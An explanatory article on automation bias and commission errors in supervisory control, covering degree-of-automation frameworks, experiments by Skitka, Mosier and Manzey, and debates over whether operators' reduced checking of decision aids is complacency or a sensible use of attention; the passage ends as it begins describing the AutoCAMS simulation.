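# Automation bias and commission errors in supervisory control: are more highly automated decision aids checked less carefully?

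## What are degree of automation, automation bias and commission errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to use the output of an automated aid in place of careful information seeking and judgement. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described it under that name in 1996. It matters most in supervisory control, where a person monitors an automated process and steps in when something goes wrong, as control room operators do, and airline crews for much of a flight. These workers often have a decision aid, a system that supports their decisions by alerting, diagnosing, recommending or acting. A person who follows such an aid when it is wrong makes a commission error. Some researchers expect these errors to become more common as the aid does more of the work, because people will check it less.

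In an early example, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared how crews handled an engine fire in a flight simulator using a paper checklist or one of two electronic checklists. Among crews whose checklist sensed the state of the aircraft automatically, 75% wrongly shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews using paper, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Mosier and her co-authors concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on it for the state of the system instead of checking the system itself. They thought that asking crews to perform the steps from memory had the same drawback.

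These percentages are less reliable than they look. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) had described what appear to be the same flights a year earlier, in which twelve crews from one airline flew a routine four-leg trip. If the researchers split the crews evenly, four crews had each type of checklist, and 75% against 25% means three crews against one. A sample that small can illustrate the problem but is far too small to measure how often it occurs.

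The two electronic checklists also differed from each other. With one, the crew had to acknowledge each completed item by hand, while the other marked items as complete without any action from the crew. Both are automated, but the second is more automated than the first, and the rest of the subject depends on defining that difference.

### Stages and levels

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the most widely used description of partial automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises their scheme as sorting systems by which stages of human information processing they support and by the level of support within each stage, meaning how much of that stage's work the system takes over from the person.

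The scheme has four stages. A system can gather and filter data (information acquisition), work out what the data mean (information analysis), choose what to do (action selection) and do it (action implementation). Take a patient in intensive care whose blood pressure is falling:

| Stage | Support at a low level | Support at a high level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The monitor displays every reading and highlights the abnormal ones | The monitor displays only the readings that its software selects |
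| Information analysis | A general alarm sounds | A message names the cause, such as internal bleeding |
| Action selection | The system lists several possible treatments | The system recommends one treatment |
| Action implementation | An infusion pump delivers a dose that a nurse has set and started | The pump sets, delivers and adjusts the dose without a nurse |

Automation has more levels than two columns can show. Sheridan and William Verplank had already drawn up a scale for decisions in 1978. Near the bottom, the machine offers the person a selection of options. Higher up, it chooses one and may carry it out unless the person vetoes it. At the top, it decides alone.

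The level of automation can differ from one stage to the next. For example, software can make a diagnosis on its own while the doctor chooses the treatment unaided, or the reverse.

### Degree of automation

Wickens and four colleagues combined the two properties in 2010 into a single ordering, the degree of automation. It comes down to three rules, and each of them assumes that the systems are otherwise equal:

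1. A higher level within a stage is more automation.
2. Support for a later stage is more automation.
3. It follows that higher levels together with more stages are more automation.

In practice, systems that support a later stage nearly always support the earlier ones too, which makes their degrees of automation easy to compare. Each system has four levels, one per stage, with 0 where the person works unaided. System B has a higher degree of automation than system A if B's level is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more.

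Suppose the hospital system highlights abnormal readings and names the cause, but leaves treatment to the doctor. If we count a low level as 1 and a high level as 2, its list is (1, 2, 0, 0). This is information analysis support. If the system also recommends a treatment, the list becomes (1, 2, 2, 0), which is action selection support. If it then delivers the treatment once the doctor confirms, the last entry also rises above 0, which is action implementation support. Each system does everything the previous one does and more, so their order is clear. Manzey and colleagues compared aids of these three types.

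The three rules can't be used to rank two other systems. One names the cause and does nothing more, at (1, 2, 0, 0). The other sounds only a general alarm but lists some possible treatments, at (1, 1, 1, 0). The first is ahead on analysis and the second on action selection. Ranking them would require deciding how many steps of level an extra stage is worth, and no one has a scale for measuring that.

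The lists also don't measure the distance between levels. Their numbers are ranks, so a 2 does not mean twice as much automation as a 1, and the step from diagnosis to recommendation may matter far more, or far less, to the person in charge than the step from recommendation to action. "High" automation in one experiment also need not match "high" automation in another. The ordering can therefore support a claim that errors rise or fall as automation increases, but not a claim about how many errors each unit of automation adds.

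### Two kinds of error, and two names for not checking

An aid can fail by staying silent or by giving false advice. A nurse makes an omission error by missing a patient's bleeding because the general alarm stayed off. If the system instead diagnoses bleeding when the real cause is an allergic reaction, a doctor who follows that advice and treats the patient for bleeding makes a commission error.

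The definition of a commission error covers two cases that look identical from the outside: people who followed the aid without looking at any other information, and people who looked, saw that the information contradicted the aid, and followed the aid anyway.

Automation bias is a way of making decisions that only sometimes leads to errors. A doctor who accepts all of an aid's diagnoses without looking at the readings is biased in this sense even if every diagnosis is right. The bias shows up in outcomes only when the aid fails, so researchers build failures into their experiments.

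Complacency, an older term from research on monitoring, means monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires. Someone who checks a gauge once an hour is complacent only if the gauge needed checking more often. For a decision aid, the natural standard is verification, which means checking the aid's output against independent information before acting on it. An operator who opens only one of the three readings needed to confirm a diagnosis falls two readings short of that standard.

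The terms overlap, and authors do not always distinguish them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias together because researchers had mostly treated them as separate subjects. Manzey and colleagues equate following an aid's advice without verifying it with an operator's complacency towards an automated process. They consider it a decision bias in the strict sense when a person has the contradictory evidence in hand and still sides with the aid. Writing on AI policy often uses "automation bias" more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term for over-reliance on AI systems in general.

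### The basic demonstration

People also miss things without an aid, so a count of errors made with an aid proves little unless it is compared with a count made without one. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) provides this comparison. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what is evidently the same experiment.

Eighty students performed a simplified flight task on a single screen. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and a map, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do, while the other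 half had only the gauges and the map.

The aid failed on twelve events. On six it gave no prompt, and on the other six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was not completely reliable and that the other instruments were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
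| Wrong directives followed (of 6) | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses on the other events (of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of those events. Both groups had the same tasks and events, so general inattention cannot explain the gap. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong directives, though they could have checked each one just by looking at another part of the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

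Students with the aid responded correctly to about 5 more events in 100, on average, than students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The abstract of the published paper reports that people without the aid did better, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on the consequences of missed events and wrong actions. In an aircraft or a hospital, one wrong action can easily outweigh five better responses to routine events.

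Excessive trust in the aid does not seem to explain the result either. The aid correctly notified the students of 94% of events, but they estimated about 81% on average and still followed its wrong directives. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for recording whether they check it.

The evidence on commission errors is weaker than the evidence on omissions in one respect. The 65% figure has no control to compare it with, because students without an aid had no directive to follow. The checklist simulation did have a control group, since crews with a paper checklist could also shut down an engine, and a quarter of them reportedly did. People would therefore have taken some of the wrong actions they take with an aid even if they had not had one.

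Skitka and colleagues also compared an aid with no aid, the lowest degree of automation. Their aid both announced events and recommended responses. The experiment had no condition in which the aid only announced events, so it did not test whether such an aid would have misled people less.

### The prediction

Manzey and colleagues predicted that higher degrees of automation would lead to "less careful automation monitoring and a resulting higher number of commission errors", and tested this with students who supervised a simulated life-support system. They also expected worse return-to-manual performance, which is how well a person does the task alone after the automation has stopped working. Poor return-to-manual performance is a separate problem from commission errors, because people know when the aid has stopped, whereas wrong advice looks just like the good advice that came before it.

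The word "resulting" turns the prediction about errors into a chain with two links:

1. A higher degree of automation reduces verification.
2. Reduced verification produces more commission errors.

Earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe had already given some support for the second link. Most of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had not verified it properly, and only a minority of those who had checked everything necessary made the error.

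Still, either link can fail while the other holds. Suppose, as an invented example, that confirming a diagnosis takes three readings, and that 80% of people open all three when the aid only diagnoses, but only 50% do when it also acts. The first link holds, because people check less when the aid does more. If everyone who skips a reading follows a wrong diagnosis and everyone who opens all three rejects it, commission errors rise from 20% to 50%, so the second link holds too. But if one reading is enough to expose the fault and everyone opens that one first, checking falls by the same amount and nobody makes a commission error with either aid. The second link can also fail if people look at all three readings and follow the aid anyway. Commission errors are then frequent with both aids and have little to do with the amount of checking.

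The first link fails if people verify a highly automated aid just as carefully as a less automated one. Even then, commission errors could increase, because someone who only has to press "confirm" has one chance to notice that a recommendation is wrong, rather than the several chances that come with carrying it out step by step. An experimenter who counted only errors would see the predicted increase and wrongly attribute it to reduced checking. A test of the whole chain therefore has to record which information people opened before they acted, as well as what they did.

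## Why might people check a more highly automated aid less?

More automation is predicted to cause more commission errors because people verify the aid's advice less. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for reduced verification, but not all of them support this prediction. An explanation supports it only if the factor it cites changes when the aid takes over another step of the work. Suppose people skip a third of the checks both with an aid that only diagnoses and with one that diagnoses and treats. They check both aids too little, but the degree of automation makes no difference.

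Three of the explanations go back at least to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), which combined cognitive, social and motivational processes to predict when people use automation. People may save mental effort by taking a machine's advice, think the machine is more capable, or feel less responsible for work they share with it. The other three explanations are competing tasks, the lack of any penalty for not checking, and the loss of hands-on experience.

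### Attention and effort

People who supervise a machine usually have other work that isn't automated. Because their attention is limited, they shift it from the automated task to the tasks that would fail without them. A doctor in charge of six patients will look less often at the one whose treatment an aid has taken over, and this may be the best use of the doctor's time.

A higher degree of automation gives the doctor more reason to look elsewhere, because more of the job gets done without anyone's attention. But it also removes work that competes with checking. A doctor whose aid only diagnoses has to choose and give the treatment, and both tasks take attention away from checking the diagnosis. Checking falls only if the freed attention goes to the other patients rather than to this patient's readings.

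One result from Manzey and colleagues fits the attention explanation. While their students dealt with faults in the simulated life-support system, they also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute. Students with action implementation support got better at this side task as soon as they had the aid. Those with the two less automated aids improved more slowly, and those without an aid hardly improved. Attention may well have moved from the aid to the side task. But the researchers suggest that students with the less automated aids improved more slowly because they had to remember repair steps, which left them less memory to spare. If people with nothing else to do also checked the aid too little, that would be stronger evidence against the attention explanation than any side-task result could be for it.

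Checking also takes mental effort, and people may accept an aid's advice to avoid that effort, much as they rely on rules of thumb. But this alone doesn't explain why they would check a more highly automated aid less. Confirming a diagnosis requires the same readings whether or not the aid goes on to treat the patient, so skipping them saves the same effort.

People may check a more highly automated aid less because it plans the response for them, and planning the response involves some checking. To treat bleeding, a doctor has to find out where the blood is coming from, and failing to find a source is a sign that the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor whose aid only diagnoses therefore does some of the checking while planning treatment. Once the aid also recommends a transfusion, checking becomes a separate task that the doctor can skip. If this explanation is right, people should skip hard checks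 before easy ones, and the difference between aids should disappear when planning the response requires no information that bears on the diagnosis. Consistent with the first prediction, the students in the life-support simulation checked least completely when confirming a diagnosis took the most work.

### Trust and responsibility

Some people may also infer that an aid that can carry out a repair must be good at finding the fault, and so see less point in checking its diagnosis. If so, they should rate the diagnostic ability of the more automated aid higher, and those who rate it highest should check least. A general belief that computers analyse data better than people could make checking seem pointless, but it would not by itself explain why people check one aid less than another, because the aids that Manzey and colleagues compared all gave the same diagnoses.

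The flight-task experiment by Skitka and colleagues does not fit this explanation well. Students who followed most of their aid's wrong directives estimated that it was right slightly less often than students without an aid actually were, so they did not think it superior.

Researchers usually measure belief in a machine with a questionnaire about trust. If the belief determines how much people check, people who trust the machine more should monitor it less. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged previously reported correlations between self-rated trust and monitoring. The average was -0.14 on a scale from -1 to 1, so more trusting people monitored very slightly less. Without one unusual study, the average was -0.31, which would mean that trust accounts for about 10% of the variation in monitoring.

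Both averages rest on very few people. The -0.31 comes from three correlations, two from a study of 35 people and one from a study of six. The study that Patton set aside had 45 participants and a correlation of +0.35, so its more trusting participants tended to look at more information. Patton left it out because participants had to click to reveal the extra information, which takes more effort than glancing at a display. But the students in the life-support simulation also had to click to reveal each reading. The omitted study is arguably the most relevant of the set to whether people verify a decision aid. Weighting all four correlations by sample size gives about -0.04, which is practically zero.

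Trust is not much better at predicting whether people act on what a machine tells them. Patton found an average correlation of 0.15, which means trust accounted for about 2% of the variation. One experiment in the set compared two degrees of automation, and the correlation was weaker at the higher degree (0.09) than at the lower (0.30). Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. A US Army report by Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, still described the match between self-reported trust and actual use as unclear.

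A general questionnaire may not measure what someone thinks of one diagnosis at one moment. Even so, there is currently very little evidence that people check less because they have a high opinion of the machine.

Shared responsibility is one possible explanation. People often work less hard in a group than alone, and a person who shares a job with a machine may likewise leave some of the care to it. The person's share of the job shrinks as the degree of automation rises, which could reduce the care they take. With action implementation support, however, nothing happens until the doctor confirms, and being the only person who can stop a wrong treatment could make the doctor feel more responsible. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people how responsible they feel with each aid. If the answers were the same for all aids but checking differed, responsibility could not be the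 reason.

### Learned carelessness

Suppose a doctor starts by checking every diagnosis an automated aid gives. The aid is repeatedly right, the doctor comes to trust it more, and one day the doctor accepts a diagnosis without opening one of the readings. Nothing bad happens, and the doctor saves a minute. This small reward makes the next omission more likely, and after many repetitions the doctor checks very little. Manzey and colleagues liken this loop to what other researchers have called learned carelessness.

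The loop requires only that the aid is usually right, so it would work the same way for an aid that only diagnoses as for one that also treats the patient. A higher degree of automation could strengthen the loop if it made errors harder to notice. For example, a doctor who only presses "confirm" for a transfusion may not be at the bedside to see that it isn't helping, as a doctor giving it by hand would be. But this is an additional assumption, and it will not hold for every system. In the life-support simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair whichever aid the student had.

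The same research group tested the loop in an experiment first presented in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010). All 88 students had action implementation support. The aid gave half of them five correct diagnoses, and the other half twenty, before giving a wrong one at the end of the session. Some students in each half had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start.

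The length of the error-free run had no significant effect on how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. If carelessness built up with every correct diagnosis, more students should have followed the wrong one after twenty correct ones than after five. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 3 of 22 after twenty. Among those who had seen an early failure, 0 of 22 did so after five and 2 of 22 after twenty.

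Checking did not decline over the longer sessions either. Students who had not seen a failure opened 92.0% of the necessary readings on average, with no significant change from one half-hour block to the next, even though their trust rose over the first three blocks. Students who had seen an early failure lost much of their trust at once and needed about twenty correct diagnoses to regain it. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, and this did not fall as their trust recovered. So trust changed much as the explanation requires, but students did not check less as their trust grew.

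This is evidence against carelessness that develops within a couple of hours, but much weaker evidence about an operator who has used the same aid for ten years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually take months or years to develop outside the laboratory. The experimenters had also just warned the students to check every diagnosis, and with only eleven commission errors, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

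### Losing touch with the work

People learn about a system by working on it. A doctor who chooses a treatment has to think about what is wrong with the patient, and a doctor who gives it sees how the patient responds. When an aid recommends treatments, the doctor no longer has to choose them, and when it also gives them, the doctor loses practice in giving them. The doctor can still look at every reading, but interprets it with less situation awareness, meaning knowledge of the system's current state and where it is heading.

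This explanation depends directly on the degree of automation, because the cause is that people no longer do the steps the aid takes over. It explains poor checking better than reduced checking, because someone who understands a system less might well open more readings.

In a study by Manzey and colleagues, some faults looked so alike that students could not tell them apart from the readings alone. They had to intervene in the system and watch the effect. Only the group with action implementation support had an aid that operated the controls for them after a repair order. Most students in this group opened the necessary readings for these faults but tended to leave out the interventions. The researchers suggest that students who had stopped using the controls for repairs also stopped using them for checks.

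That looks more like a lost habit than lost understanding. If these students no longer understood the system, they should have been worse at diagnosing faults after the researchers took the aid away, but they showed no measurable loss. They had used the aid for only two hours, so a slower loss remains possible.

### Where each explanation would put the drop

The explanations differ in what should happen to checking at each of the two steps from information analysis support to action implementation support.

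| Explanation | When the aid starts to recommend actions | When the aid also carries them out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention moves to other tasks | Less checking, unless the freed attention goes into it | Less checking, with the same exception |
| People save effort | Less checking, because the person no longer needs the readings to plan a response | Less checking, if acting by hand would have required some of the readings |
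| People credit the machine with superior ability | No change | No change |
| People feel less responsible | Somewhat less checking | Less checking, unless having to confirm makes people feel more responsible |
| Carelessness grows because nothing punishes it | No change | No change, unless errors become harder to notice |
| People lose touch with the work | Poorer checking, because they no longer choose | Poorer checking, because they no longer practise |

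The best candidate explanations for why people might check a more highly automated aid less are effort, responsibility and the loss of hands-on experience. Belief in automation's superior ability and learned carelessness do not necessarily support this prediction, even if both are real and dangerous. If an experiment found that checking fell only at the second step, this would favour responsibility or lost practice over the idea that people stop checking because they no longer have to plan.

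### The integrated model

Parasuraman and Manzey did not choose between these explanations in their 2010 review. They built a single model in which complacency and most automation bias are problems of attention, arising from a "complex interaction of personal, situational, and automation-related characteristics". It has four steps:

1. The person's attitudes to technology combine with properties of the system, such as its level of automation, reliability and consistency. Together they produce a complacency potential, which is a readiness to pay less attention to that particular system.
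2. The situation affects whether this readiness changes what the person does. Competing tasks and a heavy workload make that more likely, and so can the person's own state at the time, such as tiredness.
3. If it does, the person gives the system less attention. They may leave readings unopened, or look at them without taking them in.
4. If the aid is right, the neglect has no consequences. If it is wrong, the person may make an omission or commission error.

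Two feedback loops lead from the last step back to the complacency potential. In the first, neglect has no consequences, so the potential grows, an effect called learned carelessness. In the second, the person experiences a failure, which reduces both trust and the potential. Manzey and colleagues expected a single failure to have a much stronger effect than a single success, and trust recovered slowly in their experiment, which is consistent with that expectation.

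Successes are far more frequent than failures, however. Suppose an aid is right 99% of the time and an operator handles 20 faults a year. On average, the operator gets one wrong diagnosis every five years, along with 99 correct ones that encourage them to relax. The wrong diagnosis makes them more careful only if they find out that it was wrong.

The model shows how the explanations could work together, but it doesn't predict how checking changes as an aid does more. A higher level of automation raises the complacency potential in step 1, but it also lightens the person's workload, which makes neglect less likely in step 2. The model doesn't quantify these effects, so it is compatible with less checking, more checking or no change. The loops are easier to test, because a long run of correct advice should reduce checking and a noticed failure should restore it.

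### The opposite prediction

People might instead check a more highly automated aid more, because it leaves them more time and attention for checking. A doctor who no longer has to choose and give a treatment could spend that time on the readings that confirm the diagnosis. Lorenz and three colleagues reported an effect of this kind in 2002, using an earlier version of the life-support simulation.

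In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) studied where pilots' attention goes when automation frees it. They had 18 Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulated arrival into New York. The pilots could let the flight computer manage the whole descent, or plan it themselves and enter each altitude and speed as they went. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked them to classify what they were thinking about.

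| Automation in use | Immediate task | Wider thoughts about the flight, such as planning ahead | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less (24 answers) | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More (120 answers) | 27% | 56% | 18% |

With more automation, the pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, and their minds didn't wander more. This fits the expectation that automation frees mental capacity. But the pilots chose the level of automation themselves, which weakens the comparison. Pilots may avoid the fully managed descent when they expect air traffic control to change its instructions, so an unsettled situation could have led them both to use less automation and to think more about the immediate task.

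Pilots can also think about the flight without checking the computer. Planning the landing, for example, is useful but does not verify that the descent will meet its next altitude. Casner and Schooler did not measure how much the pilots knew about their situation, and they suspect that some of the wider thoughts were about getting the automation to work.

Unrelated thoughts depended more on how the flight was going. They made up 21% of answers when pilots were meeting the required altitudes and speeds and 7% when they were not. They made up 25% when neither pilot was operating the automation's controls and 2% when one of them was. An aid that carries out actions gives people more of these hands-off periods, so it could encourage mind wandering, even though the level of automation made no such difference here. In other research by the same two psychologists, described in a UC Santa Barbara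 news release, pilots whom nobody interrupted admitted to unrelated thoughts up to half of the time and frequently missed events as a result.

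## Could checking less be a sensible use of attention?

A pilot can monitor well and still miss an event, because anyone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking at one when another goes wrong. *Attention and Complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) used this point to criticise research on complacency. Experimenters gave people an automated system that rarely failed, counted the failures they missed, and called them complacent if they missed many. But a system that rarely fails should be checked infrequently, and someone who checks it infrequently will miss some failures, however sensibly they divide their attention.

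Moray and Inagaki also thought that people who called operators complacent were blaming the wrong party. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

They wanted researchers to compare how often people look with how often an ideal observer would. In a short 2003 paper, Moray called people complacent if they look less often than the ideal, sceptical if they look more often, and "eutactic" if they look about as often. By this definition, researchers can't identify complacency by counting missed failures. They would have to record where people look and work out the ideal rate.

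### How often should anyone look?

The ideal rate comes from the sampling theorem in communication theory. If a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second, anyone who reads it at least 2W times per second can reconstruct it. A gauge whose fastest swings take ten seconds has a W of 0.1, so an operator needs to read it at least every five seconds. Someone who looked every ten seconds might see the needle at the same point each time and conclude that it wasn't moving.

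John Senders used the theorem to predict where people look. In his 1964 study, described in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018), five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, which is close to 2W.

The fit was much worse in later experiments with six dials, where the rate was 0.18 + 0.61W looks per second. That gives 0.47 for the fastest dial, about half of what the theorem requires, and 0.20 for the slowest, more than three times the requirement.

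The theorem gives how often an observer must look at a signal to reconstruct it. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, conceded that real observers seldom try to do this and only want to know whether the signal has gone outside its limits. The four dials in 1964 fitted the theorem because their signals all varied by the same amount and had equally distant limits. Under those conditions, looking in proportion to W is right for either purpose.

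Senders and colleagues proposed a different rule for people who watch for a signal to cross a limit. The observer accepts some small chance of missing a crossing, and looks again once the chance that the signal is out of bounds rises above that level. The accepted level depends on how much effort a look takes and how serious a miss would be. The observer should look again almost at once after a reading near the limit, but can wait longer after one in the middle of the range. If crossings are so rare that the chance never reaches the accepted level, the observer need not look again. An ideal observer would then miss every failure, which is the extreme case of Moray and Inagaki's argument.

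Eisma and colleagues tested whether people behave this way by recording the eye movements of 86 students who watched videos of six dials. The students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. Their looking rates closely matched those from Senders's six-dial experiments, although they had practised for 20 seconds and his students had practised for at least ten hours. Eisma and colleagues suggest that people mostly responded to movement they noticed out of the corner of their eye and relied little on learned rates.

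Someone checking a decision aid has no such cue, because wrong advice looks just like right advice. People may therefore be good at deciding when to look at a moving dial and still be poor at deciding when to check a diagnosis.

The ideal rate is also hard to calculate for realistic work. Wrong diagnoses are separate events with no W to measure, and an operator's other tasks change from minute to minute. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to calculate it for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Their model, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which conflicts with the simple claim that reliable systems should be checked less often. When they applied the model to earlier data, people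 with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

### What draws people's attention

Wickens and colleagues took a more descriptive approach in 2003. In their model, the chance that someone looks at a display depends on four things:

- salience, or how much the display stands out
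- effort, or how far the eyes and head have to move
- expectancy, or how often the person thinks something will change there
- value, or how much it would matter to miss a change.

An ideal observer would decide where to look based on expectancy and value, and would count effort only for the time it takes. Real people seem to give effort more weight. When Eisma and colleagues put the fastest dials in the middle of the screen, students' looking rates rose by 1.00 for each unit of W. When the fastest dials were at the outer edges, the rates rose by only 0.44, even though the dial speeds were the same, because students had to move their eyes further.

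The readings behind a reliable aid's diagnosis don't stand out, take several clicks to open, and nearly always confirm the diagnosis, so in these terms only their value favours checking them. If reliability stays the same, a higher degree of automation doesn't change expectancy and can affect checking only through salience, effort or value.

### When a check pays

A worked example with invented figures shows when skipping a check makes sense. Suppose an aid in a control room gives a wrong diagnosis 2% of the time. A check takes 15 seconds and catches 90% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs the operator 600 seconds of extra work. On average, a check saves

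0.02 × 0.9 × 600 = 10.8 seconds.

When a check saves less time on average than the 15 seconds it takes, skipping it is the better choice. An operator who never checks will then follow a wrong diagnosis about once in every 50 faults but still save time overall. If an uncaught error wastes 1,200 seconds, however, a check saves an average of 21.6 seconds, which is more than it takes. The break-even point is an error that wastes about 833 seconds, or 14 minutes.

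So this argument mostly justifies skipping checks where errors do little harm. When an error could kill a patient, a check is well worth 15 seconds, unless another patient urgently needs that time.

The calculation also assumes that the operator knows how often the aid is wrong. An aid with a 2% error rate has a 36% chance of getting 50 diagnoses in a row right, so many operators would see no errors in their first 50 and might reasonably think the aid more reliable than it is. Operators who have stopped checking also lose their best way of learning the true error rate.

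Weighing errors against neglect of other tasks is a problem in experiments too. In the flight task by Skitka and colleagues, about 6% of the aid's directives were wrong. If a glance at the gauges took one second and always exposed the error, checking was worthwhile if a wrong response was worse than about 16 seconds of neglecting the joystick. Without a stated way to weigh the two tasks against each other, we can't tell whether the students who followed wrong directives were using their attention badly.

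### What a higher degree of automation changes

Suppose that three aids are all wrong 2% of the time but do different amounts of the work. If an aid only analyzes information, the operator already needs some of the readings to plan the response. If those readings account for 5 of the 15 seconds a check takes, checking adds only 10. If the aid also recommends actions, the operator no longer needs the readings for planning, so a check adds the full 15. An aid that also carries out the actions might do damage before anyone notices, which would make an error more harmful.

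| What the aid does | Extra time for a check | Cost of an uncaught error | Average saving from a check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 10 seconds | 600 seconds | 10.8 seconds | Yes, just |
| Diagnoses and recommends | 15 seconds | 600 seconds | 10.8 seconds | No |
| Diagnoses, recommends and acts | 15 seconds | 1,200 seconds | 21.6 seconds | Yes |

With these figures, a sensible operator would stop checking when the aid starts to recommend actions and start again when it also carries them out. Different figures could change this pattern. For example, errors would do less harm if the aid could quickly undo its own actions, and the 15 seconds would matter less if the aid left the operator with nothing else to do.

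If operators were purely rational, they therefore wouldn't necessarily check less as the degree of automation rises. A drop in checking could still be rational, though, because checking may take more effort relative to its benefit.

### Counting the readings a diagnosis requires

Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin answered Moray and Inagaki with a simpler standard. They analysed the task and listed the readings a person needs to verify each possible diagnosis, rather than trying to calculate an ideal rate of looking. The life-support simulation has nine possible faults, and they report that most diagnoses take two to four specific readings to verify. Each click opens one reading for ten seconds, so the researchers can tell which ones a student opened before accepting the diagnosis. A student who opens three of the four necessary readings scores 75%.

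This score doesn't depend on whether the aid was right, so researchers can use it to detect skipped readings even on a day when nothing went wrong. They can also use it to rule out complacency in a student who opened every reading but still made a commission error. This addresses the complaint that researchers infer complacency from missed failures.

Researchers can test whether a higher degree of automation reduces verification without knowing the ideal rate of checking. They need the ideal rate only to decide whether people who check less are complacent.

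But the standard leaves out the time that checking takes, so the best strategy can fail to meet it. For example, the 15-second check of the earlier aid, whose errors each lose 1,200 seconds, might consist of three five-second readings. The first would catch 70% of the errors, the second another 15% and the third another 5%.

| Reading | Time it takes | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
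| Second | 5 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Third | 5 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

Opening all three readings is better than opening none, but opening only the first is the best use of an operator's time. An operator who did that would score 33% on the Berlin measure.

The life-support simulation may be a case where full checking doesn't save time. A repair takes 60 seconds, and the student has to control the affected subsystem by hand until a correct repair is complete. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and an uncaught error adds just one more 60-second repair. Even a perfect check would then save time only if the aid was wrong more than one time in six. On these assumptions, the students in the experiment on error-free runs, who opened over 90% of the necessary readings, were sceptical in Moray's sense. But they had been told to check every diagnosis, so a low checking score would have meant ignoring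 that instruction, which is different from using attention badly.

Manzey and colleagues predicted that students would check less completely if checking took more effort. The students did so, which fits a sensible trade-off just as well as it fits carelessness.

### Is complacency a folk concept?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued more broadly in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that complacency is a folk concept, an everyday label that passes for a scientific explanation. It replaces one vague term with another instead of breaking behaviour down into parts that researchers can measure. It is also hard to disprove because the explanation can be circular. A crew is said to have missed a warning because they were complacent, and the missed warning is then used as evidence of their complacency.

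Accident investigations give this charge some support. Aerossurance describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005. Investigators classified 75% of cases under "complacency and over familiarity", the most common classification. In one near miss in 2015, a team walked back from a work site after lunch while trains were still running on the line. They assumed it would be safe because they had done the same thing earlier that day without incident. The whole team later agreed that complacency was a factor. Only the second walk led to an investigation, although the team had taken the same risk on the first.

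Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and his co-authors in 2008. They mainly defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, three other concepts that had drawn the same criticism. They argued that researchers can measure these through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, separately from task performance.

For complacency, the reply works where someone has recorded what people checked. The Berlin measure avoids the circularity because it can show that a student who made a commission error had opened every necessary reading. Investigators who know only that a crew missed a warning have no such record, so calling the crew complacent may only restate that they missed it.

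## What did the direct test of the prediction find?

Manzey and colleagues could test the two links of the prediction separately because they recorded both what the students checked and what the students did next. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system and randomly assigned them to four groups of 14. Three groups had a decision aid, which supported information analysis in one group, action selection in another and action implementation in the third. The fourth group worked without an aid.

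### The task

The simulation, AutoCAMS 2.0, imitates control room work on a small scale. Five subsystems regulate the air in a remote space capsule: oxygen, nitrogen (which determines the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. They normally run by themselves. When the oxygen or nitrogen supply develops a fault, such as a leaking valve or one stuck open, a master alarm comes on and a clock starts counting seconds.

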